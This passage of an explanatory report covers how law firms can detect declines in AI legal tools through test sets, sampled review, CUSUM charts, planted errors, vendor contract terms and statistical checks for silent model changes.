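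Vendors also test their own products. In *From Testcase to Trust*, Alexander and Nodler (2025) describe how Thomson Reuters checks CoCounsel with automated tests, expert assessment and a changing selection of test data. Such tests may catch a fault before any customer sees it. But Guha and colleagues write that confidentiality rules can prevent a vendor from seeing how firms use its product, so the vendor's test questions may not resemble a particular firm's work.

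Several groups want to share the work of testing legal AI. Litig, a British association for legal technology, launched a charter on AI transparency in October 2025 with input from more than 300 professionals, and it aims to create an open, standard testing framework. Bird & Bird is one of five law firms in JuriAI Ring, a project with two academic institutions to create a shared index of legal AI performance. In the United States, Reed Smith and Fisher Phillips joined other firms and several vendors in a study by the independent evaluator Vals AI, according to LegalTechTalk's *Vals AI, the LLM evaluator, Announces a Market-First Legal AI Benchmarking Study*. These projects could give firms common questions and methods, but a firm would still need to repeat the tests to detect a decline in a tool's quality.

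### What a small practice can do

A solo lawyer can't mark 435 answers every quarter. A short set of questions designed to trigger failures that should almost never happen, such as inventing a case, applying an overruled decision or giving the wrong deadline, is a better use of limited time. If the tool normally makes no such mistakes and a fault raises the error rate to 10%, 30 questions give a 96% chance of seeing at least one mistake.

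One failure doesn't prove that the tool has got worse. If its normal failure rate on these questions is 1%, at least one failure will turn up in about a quarter of 30-question runs. The lawyer should repeat the failed question several times and try a few similar ones. A lawyer with no time for 30 questions could rerun one fixed task after each update they hear about. That takes a few minutes, but it would reveal only a large change or one that happened to affect that task.

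Small practices can measure quality much better by pooling their questions. Fifty practices that use the same product could each contribute ten questions and have a set of 500. A bar association, law library or independent evaluator could keep the questions private, run them through the product and share only the scores. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has evaluated face recognition systems periodically since 1994, using private data so that vendors can't prepare for the test. Guha and colleagues suggest that bar associations could encourage lawyers to help with legal tests by giving them credit towards their required training.

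Williams is sceptical of leaving each organisation to measure its own tools. The tests are usually small, their methods vary, and each organisation starts from scratch. He cites a proposal by law librarians and academics for a shared test, repeated every quarter. Universities may be reluctant to maintain one, because rerunning an old test on a new product has little research value, as Guha and colleagues note.

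A shared set also needs contributors from different kinds of practice. LegalBenchmarks.ai, which compares AI tools on legal drafting, recruited more than 40 legal experts from different industries and jurisdictions, according to Label Studio. The project's organiser found that varied expertise mattered more than the number of tests, since a contract that suits a technology start-up may not suit a drug company. For now, many small practices will have to rely on summaries of one-off studies, such as the one Oregon State Bar's *Beyond the Hype* gives of Vals AI's research test.

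### Tasks outside the set

A test set reveals problems only in the tasks it contains. A firm that tests its tool only on property law won't learn that the tool has got worse at employment law.

The form of the questions matters as well as their subject. Allens asks single questions with no follow-up, and acknowledges that its test leaves out work such as summarising long documents and extracting clauses from contracts. Such a set would have missed the Claude Code bug of March 2026, which appeared only after a user had left a session idle for more than an hour. A firm could now add a task with a long break in the middle, but it would have had little reason to include one before the bug became known.

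## Sampling finished work to catch a drop

Unlike a test set, a firm's output contains every kind of work its lawyers do. A firm that regularly takes a random sample of its documents and checks them thoroughly will eventually notice a lasting decline in any common kind of work. This takes more effort than running a test set, because the reviewer has no agreed answers to compare the documents with.

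### Choosing and reviewing the documents

A firm that samples, say, 20 documents a week should have software pick them from a full list of the work done with the tool, because lawyers who choose their own examples tend to pick memorable ones. The list should include drafts that lawyers threw away and searches in which the tool found nothing. The firm also has to save the tool's original drafts, which most lawyers overwrite as they edit.

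The reviewer is a lawyer who has not worked on the matter or seen the AI draft. They first read the client's question and the sources, and note what the document should cover. Then they check the whole finished document and record any serious errors. They open the AI draft only after that, and check it against the same sources.

This order limits automation bias, which affected even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar precaution for auditing *AI judges*, models that grade another AI system's output. The auditor should not know the judge's verdict beforehand.

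The firm also needs a written definition of a serious error. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but often disagreed about which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. If a strict and a lenient lawyer took turns reviewing, the error rate would seem to change whenever they swapped.

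An AI judge could read every document at little cost, but it would be poor at detecting omissions. Across eight designs that Abou Mrad and colleagues discuss, judges did little better than chance at telling a complete clinical note from the same note with one fact removed, though they were good at detecting added or altered facts. A firm could therefore use a judge to look for altered quotations and have lawyers review a random sample that includes documents the judge has passed.

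### Errors in the draft and errors that got through

Reviewers record whether each sampled document had a serious error in the AI draft, which measures the tool's quality, and whether it had one in the finished version, which measures the quality of the work clients receive.

If errors become more common in drafts but not in finished documents, the tool has got worse and reviewers are catching the extra errors. A firm that counted only the errors in finished documents would not know how much it now depended on those reviewers. If errors become more common only in finished documents, the tool is no worse but reviewers have become less careful, which a firm would miss if it counted only the errors in drafts.

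Checking drafts also reveals a drop sooner, because drafts contain more errors than finished documents. If the share of faulty drafts rises from 5% to 10% and reviewers catch 75% of the errors, the share of faulty finished documents rises from 1.25% to 2.5%. With the method described next, and at the same rate of false alarms, the firm would need to check about 100 drafts or about 210 finished documents to detect the change.

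### Adding up weak evidence

A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence that quality has dropped. It belongs to a family of methods that manufacturers developed and hospitals now use, according to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025). *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* recommends it for detecting small, gradual changes, which period-to-period comparisons tend to miss.

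Suppose the firm wants to detect a rise in faulty drafts from 5% to 10%. It starts at zero and updates the total after each document:

- A draft with a serious error adds ln(0.10 ÷ 0.05), or 0.693.
- A clean draft adds ln(0.90 ÷ 0.95), which is −0.054, so the total falls slightly.
- If the total would drop below zero, it stays at zero.
- If the total reaches 3, the alarm sounds.

An error adds much more to the total than a clean draft subtracts, because an error is twice as likely at a 10% error rate as at 5%, while a clean draft is only slightly less likely. It takes nearly 13 clean drafts to cancel one error. When the total is 3, the results since it was last zero are about 20 times (e³) as likely at the 10% rate as at 5%.

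For example, one error raises the total from zero to 0.69, and ten clean documents then lower it to 0.15. Two more errors in a row raise it to 1.54. When the total starts at zero, it takes at least five errors to set off the alarm. Five errors within 13 documents will do so, as will six within 27.

The total can't go below zero because a long good record would otherwise hide a later decline. Without that limit, 500 documents at a 5% error rate would take the total to about −8 on average. If the error rate then doubled, the total would reach 3 only after roughly another 550 documents.

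### Speed, false alarms and cost

A standard approximation gives the average time to an alarm for a threshold h:

Documents until a real drop sets off the alarm = (h + e⁻ʰ − 1) ÷ 0.0207

Documents between false alarms = (eʰ − h − 1) ÷ 0.0167

Before the limit at zero is applied, the total rises by an average of 0.0207 per document at a 10% error rate and falls by an average of 0.0167 at 5%. With a threshold of 3, the alarm comes about 100 documents after quality drops, and false alarms come about once every 960 documents if it hasn't dropped. Both document counts are somewhat low because the total usually jumps past 3 instead of landing on it.

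At 20 documents a week, detecting the drop takes about five weeks, which is most of the 47 days that the Claude Code episode of spring 2026 lasted. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning lasted only 15 days, so this sample could easily have missed it. A larger drop takes less time to detect. If the error rate jumped to 20%, the same chart would signal after about 30 documents, or a week and a half.

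The table shows other choices for the rise from 5% to 10%, assuming a lawyer needs an hour to review each document and its draft.

| Documents a week | Threshold | Weeks to detect the drop | Weeks between false alarms | Reviewer hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 96 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 13 | 20 |
| 20 | 3 | 5 | 48 | 20 |
| 20 | 4 | 7 | 148 | 20 |
| 40 | 3 | 2.5 | 24 | 40 |
| 40 | 4 | 4 | 74 | 40 |

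At 20 documents a week, raising the threshold from 3 to 4 delays detection by about two weeks but cuts false alarms by two-thirds. To get faster warning without more false alarms, the firm has to review more documents. It could save time by checking one citation from each of many documents, but that would not reveal omissions.

The chart also depends on an accurate baseline. If the tool's normal error rate is 7% and the firm assumes 5%, false alarms will occur about once every 270 documents instead of every 960. The firm should measure the baseline with the same kind of sample and the same reviewers it will use for monitoring, since the error rate on a test set may be quite different.

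A run of difficult work can also set off the alarm. A *risk-adjusted* CUSUM allows for this by giving each document its own expected error rate. Suppose the tool normally makes a serious error in 2% of leases and 12% of tax memos, and the firm wants to detect a doubling of the odds of an error. An error in a lease then adds 0.67 to the running total and a clean lease subtracts 0.02, while an error in a tax memo adds 0.58 and a clean one subtracts 0.11. A month of tax work will still produce more errors, but it is much less likely to cause a false alarm than it would be without the adjustment.

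A single chart can still hide a decline in one field. A firm could keep a separate chart for its tax lawyers, but if only four of the 20 weekly documents came from them, a doubling from 5% to 10% would take about 25 weeks to detect. For a small practice that samples only four documents a week, the method is useful mainly for catching large drops.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

The sample gives a rough catch rate because it shows how many draft errors survived into the finished documents. The true catch rate may be lower, since the sample's reviewer can also miss errors. Planting known errors avoids this problem.

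Many airports do something similar. Their X-ray systems occasionally add a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the picture of a real bag, and record whether the security officer spots it. Because real threats are so uncommon, the false ones give officers practice and feedback they would otherwise rarely get. Planted errors could likewise help lawyers stay alert to errors that have become rare.

A law firm could change a deadline in an AI draft, or remove one contract from a list of those that restrict a change of ownership, and see whether the lawyer reviewing it notices. A planted error that reached a court would be worse than an ordinary mistake, because somebody at the firm would have put it there on purpose. The firm therefore needs strict safeguards:

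- Use copies of closed matters where possible, and never plant errors in urgent work or in a version that is ready to file or send.
- Record every planted error, and block the document from leaving the firm until a second person has confirmed that the error is gone.
- Tell the lawyer about the error as soon as they finish the review.
- Tell staff in advance that the firm plants errors, and don't charge clients for the time.

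Planting errors in closed matters is safer but may overstate the catch rate, because lawyers who suspect a test will probably read more carefully. If most of the planted errors are invented cases, lawyers will catch nearly all of them and the firm will learn little about omissions. Errors found in the random sample are good models for the planted ones, as are the kinds of omission that reviewers are likely to miss.

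Small numbers also limit what the firm can conclude. If lawyers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, the catch rate is 75%, but the true rate could be from about 60% to 86%. Five planted errors are too few to give an individual lawyer a meaningful score. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* similarly recommends combining results to get enough data, and using a large set of false threats that represent the real ones. A firm should use the results to judge its review process as a whole, and be very cautious about using them to rank lawyers.

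### Comparing two reviewers

Two lawyers can also estimate how many errors have been missed, without planting any errors, by independently reviewing the same batch of drafts. Suppose one finds 12 serious errors, the other finds 10, and 8 of the errors are found by both.

The second lawyer found 8 of the first lawyer's 12 errors, which suggests a catch rate of two-thirds. If the 10 errors the second lawyer found are two-thirds of the total, there are 15 errors in all:

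12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

Together the lawyers found 14 different errors out of an estimated 15, so they probably both missed about one. The first lawyer found 12, which gives an estimated catch rate of 80%. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The method assumes that one lawyer's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other found it. In practice, both will find the obvious errors and may miss the same subtle ones, which makes the estimate too low. If the drafts also contained 10 omissions that neither lawyer would notice, the calculation would still give 15 errors when the real number was 25. Planting a few omissions in the drafts would show whether both lawyers miss errors of this kind.

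### Random samples in electronic discovery

Litigators already sample for omissions in electronic discovery, the process of finding and handing over digital documents relevant to a lawsuit. A collection can contain millions of documents, so software predicts which are relevant, and lawyers for the side producing them read some and set the rest aside unread. They can estimate how many relevant documents they missed by checking a random sample of those set aside, which is called an *elusion test*.

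*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of electronic discovery specialists, gives an example in which reviewers have found 30,000 relevant documents and left 100,000 unread. They sample 383 of the unread documents and find five relevant ones. That suggests they missed about 1,300 relevant documents, for a recall of 96%, although they could have missed as many as about 3,000. A firm could run the same test on contracts in which its AI tool found no restriction on a change of ownership.

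An elusion test can be misleading if it samples from the wrong group. The law firm Redgrave compared two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. One review used older prediction software and a 24-person team. A sample of the documents the software discarded contained no relevant ones, so the software reported 100% recall. An expert checked a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the earlier decisions and put recall at 64%, according to ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*.

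The difference came from relevant documents that the team had read and wrongly marked as irrelevant. The elusion test could not find them because it sampled only the software's discards. In the same way, a firm that sampled only the AI drafts its lawyers had accepted unchanged would miss errors the lawyers had introduced. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the other review, which used generative AI, found 88% of the relevant documents.

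Courts disagree about how much sampling to require. An ACEDS article describes two large US cases, one over assaults on Uber passengers and the other over insulin prices, in which judges found elusion tests alone insufficient and required samples from the whole collection. Its author works for an electronic discovery company and has advised plaintiffs in both cases, so he has an interest in wider sampling.

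In August 2026 a federal court in Washington, DC, took a narrower view of sampling, according to *A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied* (Berman, 2026). The parties had agreed to sample documents marked irrelevant. The court refused to require a sample of those marked relevant, because it would show only whether a party had handed over too much. It also refused to require another check of documents excluded before the review began, since the parties already planned to sample those.

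A party that receives documents may find it hard to demand more checks. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in July 2026, a court required a party seeking details of the other side's search to identify a specific deficiency, according to New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026). Lawyers who sample carefully still usually do so only once per case. To detect a decline in the tool's quality, a firm would have to repeat the same sample over time and compare the results.

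### Monitoring AI in radiology

Hospitals have more experience with continuous monitoring. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 AI programs it built for radiology, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff get automatic alerts about technical failures, check charts every week and review each program once a year.

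Some of the most useful signals are simple. The weekly number of runs for two programs dropped to zero, which showed that scans were no longer reaching them. One cause was a change in how technicians labelled the scans. A law firm could count how many sources its research tool cites per answer and how often it finds nothing. A sudden change in either could reveal a broken index long before a reviewer noticed a missing case.

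Other projects monitor what the AI finds. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a feasibility study that used risk-adjusted CUSUM charts to track how often chest X-ray programs reported each type of finding. The charts could signal that a program had begun reporting a finding too often or too rarely, without anyone checking individual X-rays. The researchers adjusted only for patients' age and sex, so an unusual mix of patients could still cause a false alarm. If a contract tool normally finds change-of-control clauses in 20% of supply contracts and the figure falls to 10%, a firm has a similar reason to investigate.

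Radiologists can also compare their results with other hospitals' through Assess-AI, a national registry described in the American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026). A language model extracts the diagnosis from each radiologist's report, and the registry measures how often the AI program agreed with it. Each hospital can also follow its own trend. But a radiologist who follows a wrong suggestion will agree with the AI, so automation bias could make a declining program look reliable. Measuring how much lawyers change their AI drafts would have the same weakness.

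In 2026 the college approved a professional standard that advises hospitals to keep an inventory of their AI tools and versions, test each tool locally, monitor it for declining performance and set rules for when to stop using it. The legal profession has no comparable national registry. In England, though, the solicitors' regulator, the SRA, asked about quality checks before it authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to recover debts. It also noted that Garfield's system can't propose case law, which removes one major source of error.

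### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI products that count as medical devices. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. These duties apply once something has gone wrong and do not require anyone to sample the AI's output.

The FDA's guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use has been a draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency aims to finish it during its 2027 financial year. In August 2026 the agency also published a discussion paper on generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) says the discussion paper suggests repeating standard tests periodically, having clinicians review samples of output and monitoring for declining performance.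 These measures are close to the system described above.

None of these suggestions is binding. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither guidance nor a proposed change of policy. Lenz adds that the FDA might need new legal powers to require such monitoring. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA had received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

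On December 3, 2026, the healthcare safety organisation ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. ECRI is looking for hospitals to help develop the method, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals that buy AI devices to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device out of service.

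The European Union's AI Act formally requires more. Article 72 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on their performance for as long as the systems are in use. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to monitor them according to the maker's instructions, keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and report serious incidents. The Act does not set a sample size or a threshold for an alarm.

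The Act originally scheduled these duties for August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for those in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Most law firms' tools would fall outside these duties anyway, because the Act's high-risk list covers AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but not a private lawyer's research or drafting tool.

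### Whether complaints come sooner

When thousands of users can see that something is wrong, their complaints will usually come before an alarm based on 20 documents a week. In both of Anthropic's episodes, people began complaining weeks before the company identified the faults.

Whether a firm can spot a drop in quality from its lawyers' reports depends on how many errors they notice and how many of those they report. Suppose a firm produces 470 AI-assisted documents a week, and the share with a serious error rises from 5% to 10%. If lawyers notice 75% of the errors but report only one in ten of those, the number of reports rises from about two a week to between three and four, an increase that would be hard to tell from chance variation. If they report half, the number rises from about nine a week to 18, and the firm could spot the change within a week or two.

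People in most workplaces probably report few of the problems they find. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* says that reports of harm are not enough for monitoring AI, because people report so few problems with medical devices. It suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays the AI has called normal.

Even when people report problems, the pattern may be hard to see. Specialists at the Mayo Clinic filed many reports about a program that kept failing on scans of arteries in the head and neck. Cook and colleagues write that each case looked unique. Only the annual review, which combined the data, showed that the failures came from very large images and thin slices, often from a new type of scanner. These failures were obvious because the program produced nothing. Reports of subtly wrong answers would be rarer and harder to connect.

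Complaints will therefore probably reveal invented cases and garbled text sooner than the sample will. Sampling works better for omitted clauses and misread facts, because most lawyers won't notice them. A button that saves the question, answer and date would make complaints more useful, and the firm could chart the weekly number of complaints separately. It should keep the reported documents out of the random sample, since they would raise the measured error rate even if the tool hadn't changed. If complaints suddenly increase, the firm can immediately draw 100 random documents from that week's work instead of waiting five weeks to collect them.

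## Finding out whether the model behind the tool has changed

Sampling finished work and running test questions both take lawyers many hours. A firm that knew when each update happened could save its most thorough checks for the days that follow. It should start by asking the companies involved for the dates. If they won't say, or the firm can't verify their answer, outsiders can test some models for changes at very little cost.

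### What model makers disclose

The Silent Updates Scorecard (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) scores nine model makers on what their public documents and ordinary API responses reveal about changes after release. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points out of 37, and Meta lowest, with 8. The table shows the results that matter most to a buyer.

| What the company does | Model makers, out of nine |
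|---|---|
| Gives its models versioned or dated names | 9 |
| Publishes release notes | 8 |
| Documents how to request one fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested for safety | 1 |
| Lets an outsider link the model that answers to its published evaluation | 0 |

Release notes are less helpful than the table suggests, because most cover new models and prices. Only three or four of the nine companies (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in how an existing model behaves. Two publish their notes in a form that software can monitor.

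No company lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one in its published test results. In its system card for GPT-5, for example, OpenAI gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI doesn't specify in the card which snapshot it tested. Anthropic comes closest, reporting in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released snapshot. Some of the figures, however, are the highest from several internal versions. A law firm therefore can't assume that a published score describes the system it uses.

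Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosts, and only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model. One person did all the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The scores measure only public disclosure, so a company with a low score may still test its updates carefully and tell its largest customers more in private.

### Fixing a snapshot or accepting updates

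A company that builds on a model can request a fixed snapshot or use an alias and receive updates automatically. According to the providers' documentation, Google's updating alias "always points to the latest stable model" and Anthropic's aliases "update over time". The vendor of a legal product usually makes this choice, so a law firm has to ask its vendor which option it uses.

A fixed snapshot keeps the firm's baseline useful for longer, but only until the model maker retires the snapshot. A vendor that has skipped three versions may then have to move to a very different model within weeks. Until it moves, the vendor also misses improvements, which can be large. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as many of Harvey's legal tasks as its predecessor.

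Retirement dates can differ between hosts. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed the model until September 10. A vendor could gain time by changing hosts, though the same model may behave differently on the new one. The vendor should also check that the host runs the model it was asked for. According to its release notes, Groq automatically sends requests for some older versions of Meta's Llama models to newer ones.

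Accepting updates is less work for the vendor, but each update makes the firm's earlier test results less reliable. That may be acceptable for summarising internal emails. For court filings and contracts, a fixed snapshot with a planned replacement date is better, because the firm can test the old and new versions side by side before the switch.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) make a similar case for software companies in *Test Before You Deploy*, arguing that organisations using a hosted model should test updates themselves instead of relying on the provider. In their trials with several model versions, tests aimed at specific risks revealed declines that overall scores did not show. A law firm with little time should therefore first test the new version on deadlines, recent changes in the law and missing clauses.

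### Why a fixed snapshot can still behave differently

A snapshot fixes only the model's weights, so the provider or the legal vendor can still change the rest of the system. In August and September 2025, three faults at Anthropic made answers worse while the model names stayed the same.

Developers can reduce the variation between answers by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most likely word. But lowering the temperature doesn't stop the provider from changing the system.

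The provider also supplies the snapshot's name, so a customer who sees the expected name in an API response is trusting the provider to report it correctly. The host Replicate offers stronger evidence. It identifies each version by a *content hash*, a code calculated from the contents of the files, so any change to the files produces a different code. A tester who records the hash can request the same version later, but still has to trust Replicate to run the matching files. None of the other model makers or hosts in the scorecard offers an equivalent.

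Sometimes nobody has deliberately changed the model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) deals with systems whose behaviour varies although the provider considers the model to be the same. Even an honest vendor would then tell the firm that nothing had changed.

### What to ask the vendor

A firm can put these questions to a vendor before it buys a product and again at each renewal:

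- Which models does the product use for drafting, retrieval and checking, and which companies host them?
- Does the product request fixed snapshots or aliases?
- When did each model last change, and how did customers find out?
- When a model is overloaded or refuses a request, does another model answer, and does the lawyer see a notice?
- Does the product record which snapshot wrote each answer?

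The answers help even a small firm that can't negotiate its contract. If the vendor uses aliases, the firm knows to test more often. If the same model drafts and checks, the firm knows that one bad update could affect both steps.

### Contract terms on change

The most detailed recent model for a contract comes from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for federal agencies. GSA published an informal draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes a much revised draft from June. According to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026), the final version took effect on October 19 and includes changes that industry groups requested.

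The table shows what the two drafts would have required, and where a law firm might want more.

| Subject | GSA's drafts | What a law firm might add |
|---|---|---|
| Planned changes | 30 days' written notice of any material change, including a new model (June) | A list of changes that always count as material |
| Declines | Notice within seven days of identifying a drop in performance or truthfulness (both) | A duty to look for declines |
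| Replacement | Access to the old and new models together, for 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one (March) | The right to delay the switch if the new model fails |
| Testing | The buyer may run automated tests of the live system with its own secret questions (both) | Permission to share the results with other firms |
| Records | A summary of routing decisions, with reasons, and of the sources retrieved (March) | The snapshot that wrote each answer |
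| Emergencies | Immediate notice, then a description of possible fixes or ways to restore the old version (June) | The dates and kinds of request affected |

An obvious weakness of the seven-day rule is that the period starts only when the supplier identifies the decline. Anthropic opened its investigation in 2025 about three weeks after the first fault appeared, so a customer with this clause could have waited a month or more for a notice. A supplier that does no monitoring would also have very little to report. In April 2026, Anthropic's tests initially showed no harm from the instruction to keep answers short, so a duty to report declines would not have applied until the company tested more broadly.

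A period of access to both models helps a firm only if its test questions are ready. If the firm reruns 250 questions on the new model and a lawyer needs ten minutes to mark each answer, marking takes about 42 hours. To finish within a 15-day period, one lawyer would have to spend about half of every working day on it.

The June draft would also extend a supplier's duties to the companies behind it, including the model's developer and operator. A legal vendor can't give 30 days' notice of a change it learns about on the day it happens, so its contract with the model maker matters as much as its contract with the law firm. However, the draft exempts models embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. If a law firm's contracts had the same exemption, they might not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the most widely used AI product among large law firms.

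In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) recommends that private buyers copy the structure of GSA's final clause, which combines notice of changes, access to the next model and testing by the buyer. Zava notes that they can't assume they have the government's bargaining power. A large law firm might get most of these terms, but a solo lawyer will probably have to accept the vendor's standard contract. Bar associations could help by publishing model terms or negotiating for many small practices together.

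Firms should ask for written permission to test. Six of the nine model makers in the scorecard have terms that restrict testing by outsiders or could discourage it. Cohere, which has the second-highest score for disclosure, prohibits using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". Together AI bans "competitive analysis or benchmarking". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against using their services to build competing products.

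A law firm that checks its own research tool is not building a competing model, so the broader rules probably don't affect it. They may pose more of a risk to a legal vendor that trains its own models. Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under a rule of this kind, and news reports mentioned benchmarking as one of Anthropic's concerns.

### An early study of ChatGPT

If a provider doesn't disclose a change, a tester can send the same requests at different times and compare the answers. In the best-known early attempt, published in July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying whether a number was prime fell from about 98% to 2%, and news outlets ran headlines asking whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

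In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study showed a change in behaviour without showing a loss of ability. Every number in the original test was prime. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always that it wasn't, so neither was doing the mathematics reliably.

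The coding results had a similar problem. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running directly. With the marks removed, GPT-4's success rate rose from about 50% in March to 70% in June. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was "very difficult to say, in general," whether the models were getting better or worse.

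A change in behaviour can still cause trouble for people who depend on the old one. If a legal product finds the citations in an answer by their formatting, a new format could make the product skip its citation check, even if the citations have improved.

The 2023 study compared two versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different, so it didn't test whether a supposedly unchanged model had changed. Later researchers tried to monitor models continuously with ordinary test questions, but found it expensive. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day for $5 a day, and stopped after 40 days. Newer methods cost far less because they look for any change in the model and don't measure whether its answers are right.

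### Tracking the probabilities of one token

A *log probability*, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a possible next token. A probability of 50% gives a logprob of −0.69, and a probability of 1% gives −4.61. Some APIs return the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the answer.

Logprobs can show that a model has changed even when its answer stays the same. If the probability of "must" falls from 90% to 80%, the model will probably still write "must", but the logprob will fall from −0.11 to −0.22.

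The difficulty is that logprobs also vary slightly when nothing has changed, because a provider processes each request together with other customers' requests and may send it to different chips. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, solve this with a simple statistical test:

1. Send the model the single letter "x", and ask for one token of output with its logprobs. Do this ten times.
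2. Repeat the ten requests later.
3. For each token that appears in the results, calculate its average logprob in the earlier group and in the later one. If a token is missing from one response, use the lowest logprob in that response.
4. Take the difference between the two averages for each token, ignore the sign, and average these differences. The result is the score.
5. Shuffle all 20 responses, split them at random into two groups of ten and calculate the score again. Do this many times.

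Suppose three tokens have average logprobs of −0.40, −1.60 and −2.90 in the earlier group, and −0.52, −1.45 and −2.99 in the later one. The differences are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.09, so the score is 0.12. If only 10 of 1,000 random splits produce a score that high, the p-value is 0.01, and the model or the system running it has probably changed.

A one-letter prompt is enough because further training and most other changes to a model alter nearly all its weights, which affects its responses even to unrelated requests. In the researchers' experiments, the longest prompt, at 33 tokens, did only about 1% better than the shortest.

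Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. It detected changes as small as one step of *fine-tuning*, here a single adjustment of the weights based on one conversation. It also reliably detected the removal of about one weight in 1,000, whereas a test with 100 algebra questions was as reliable only when one weight in 16 was removed. The method had more trouble detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computing power and changes the weights much less.

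They then sent hourly requests to 189 *endpoints* for more than four months. An endpoint is one company's service for one model, so the same model at two hosts counts as two. They found 37 likely changes at 29 endpoints, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open models, whose weights anyone can download. The true number may be higher because they set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms.

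The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They observed those endpoints for a combined total of only 6.9 years, so the true rate of changes this large could still be about 0.4 per endpoint per year. They had also asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, although Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply.

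### Watching for broken ties

Only 23% of the working endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues tried on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, returned logprobs. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, published in February 2026, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues describe a method that needs only the words the model writes. They look for *border inputs*, short requests for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely answer.

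At a temperature of zero, a model with a clear favourite gives the same answer every time, and a small change to the model won't alter it. When two answers are tied, tiny variations in the calculation make the model switch between them. Even a slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then settles on one answer. The method works in three stages:

1. Send many very short requests, three times each, at the lowest temperature. Keep those that get different answers.
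2. Choose five of these border inputs and send each one 50 times, to record how often each answer appears.
3. Later, send each of the five requests three more times and compare the answers with the record.

The researchers use five requests because one gives weak evidence. If two answers are equally likely, three attempts will all agree by chance 25% of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. If the results are independent, this will happen for all five requests only about 0.1% of the time.

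The researchers found border inputs at 78% of the 131 live endpoints they searched. They had earlier monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and detected lasting changes at eight. One of the changes appears in Together AI's public release notes. On January 29, 2026, the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Software that requested the old model by name would have received answers from the new one.

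### Checking that a reseller provides the right model

Some companies, known as *relays*, resell access to many models through one API. A relay could charge for an expensive model and secretly use a cheap one. Miao, Huang and colleagues published a test for this in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026).

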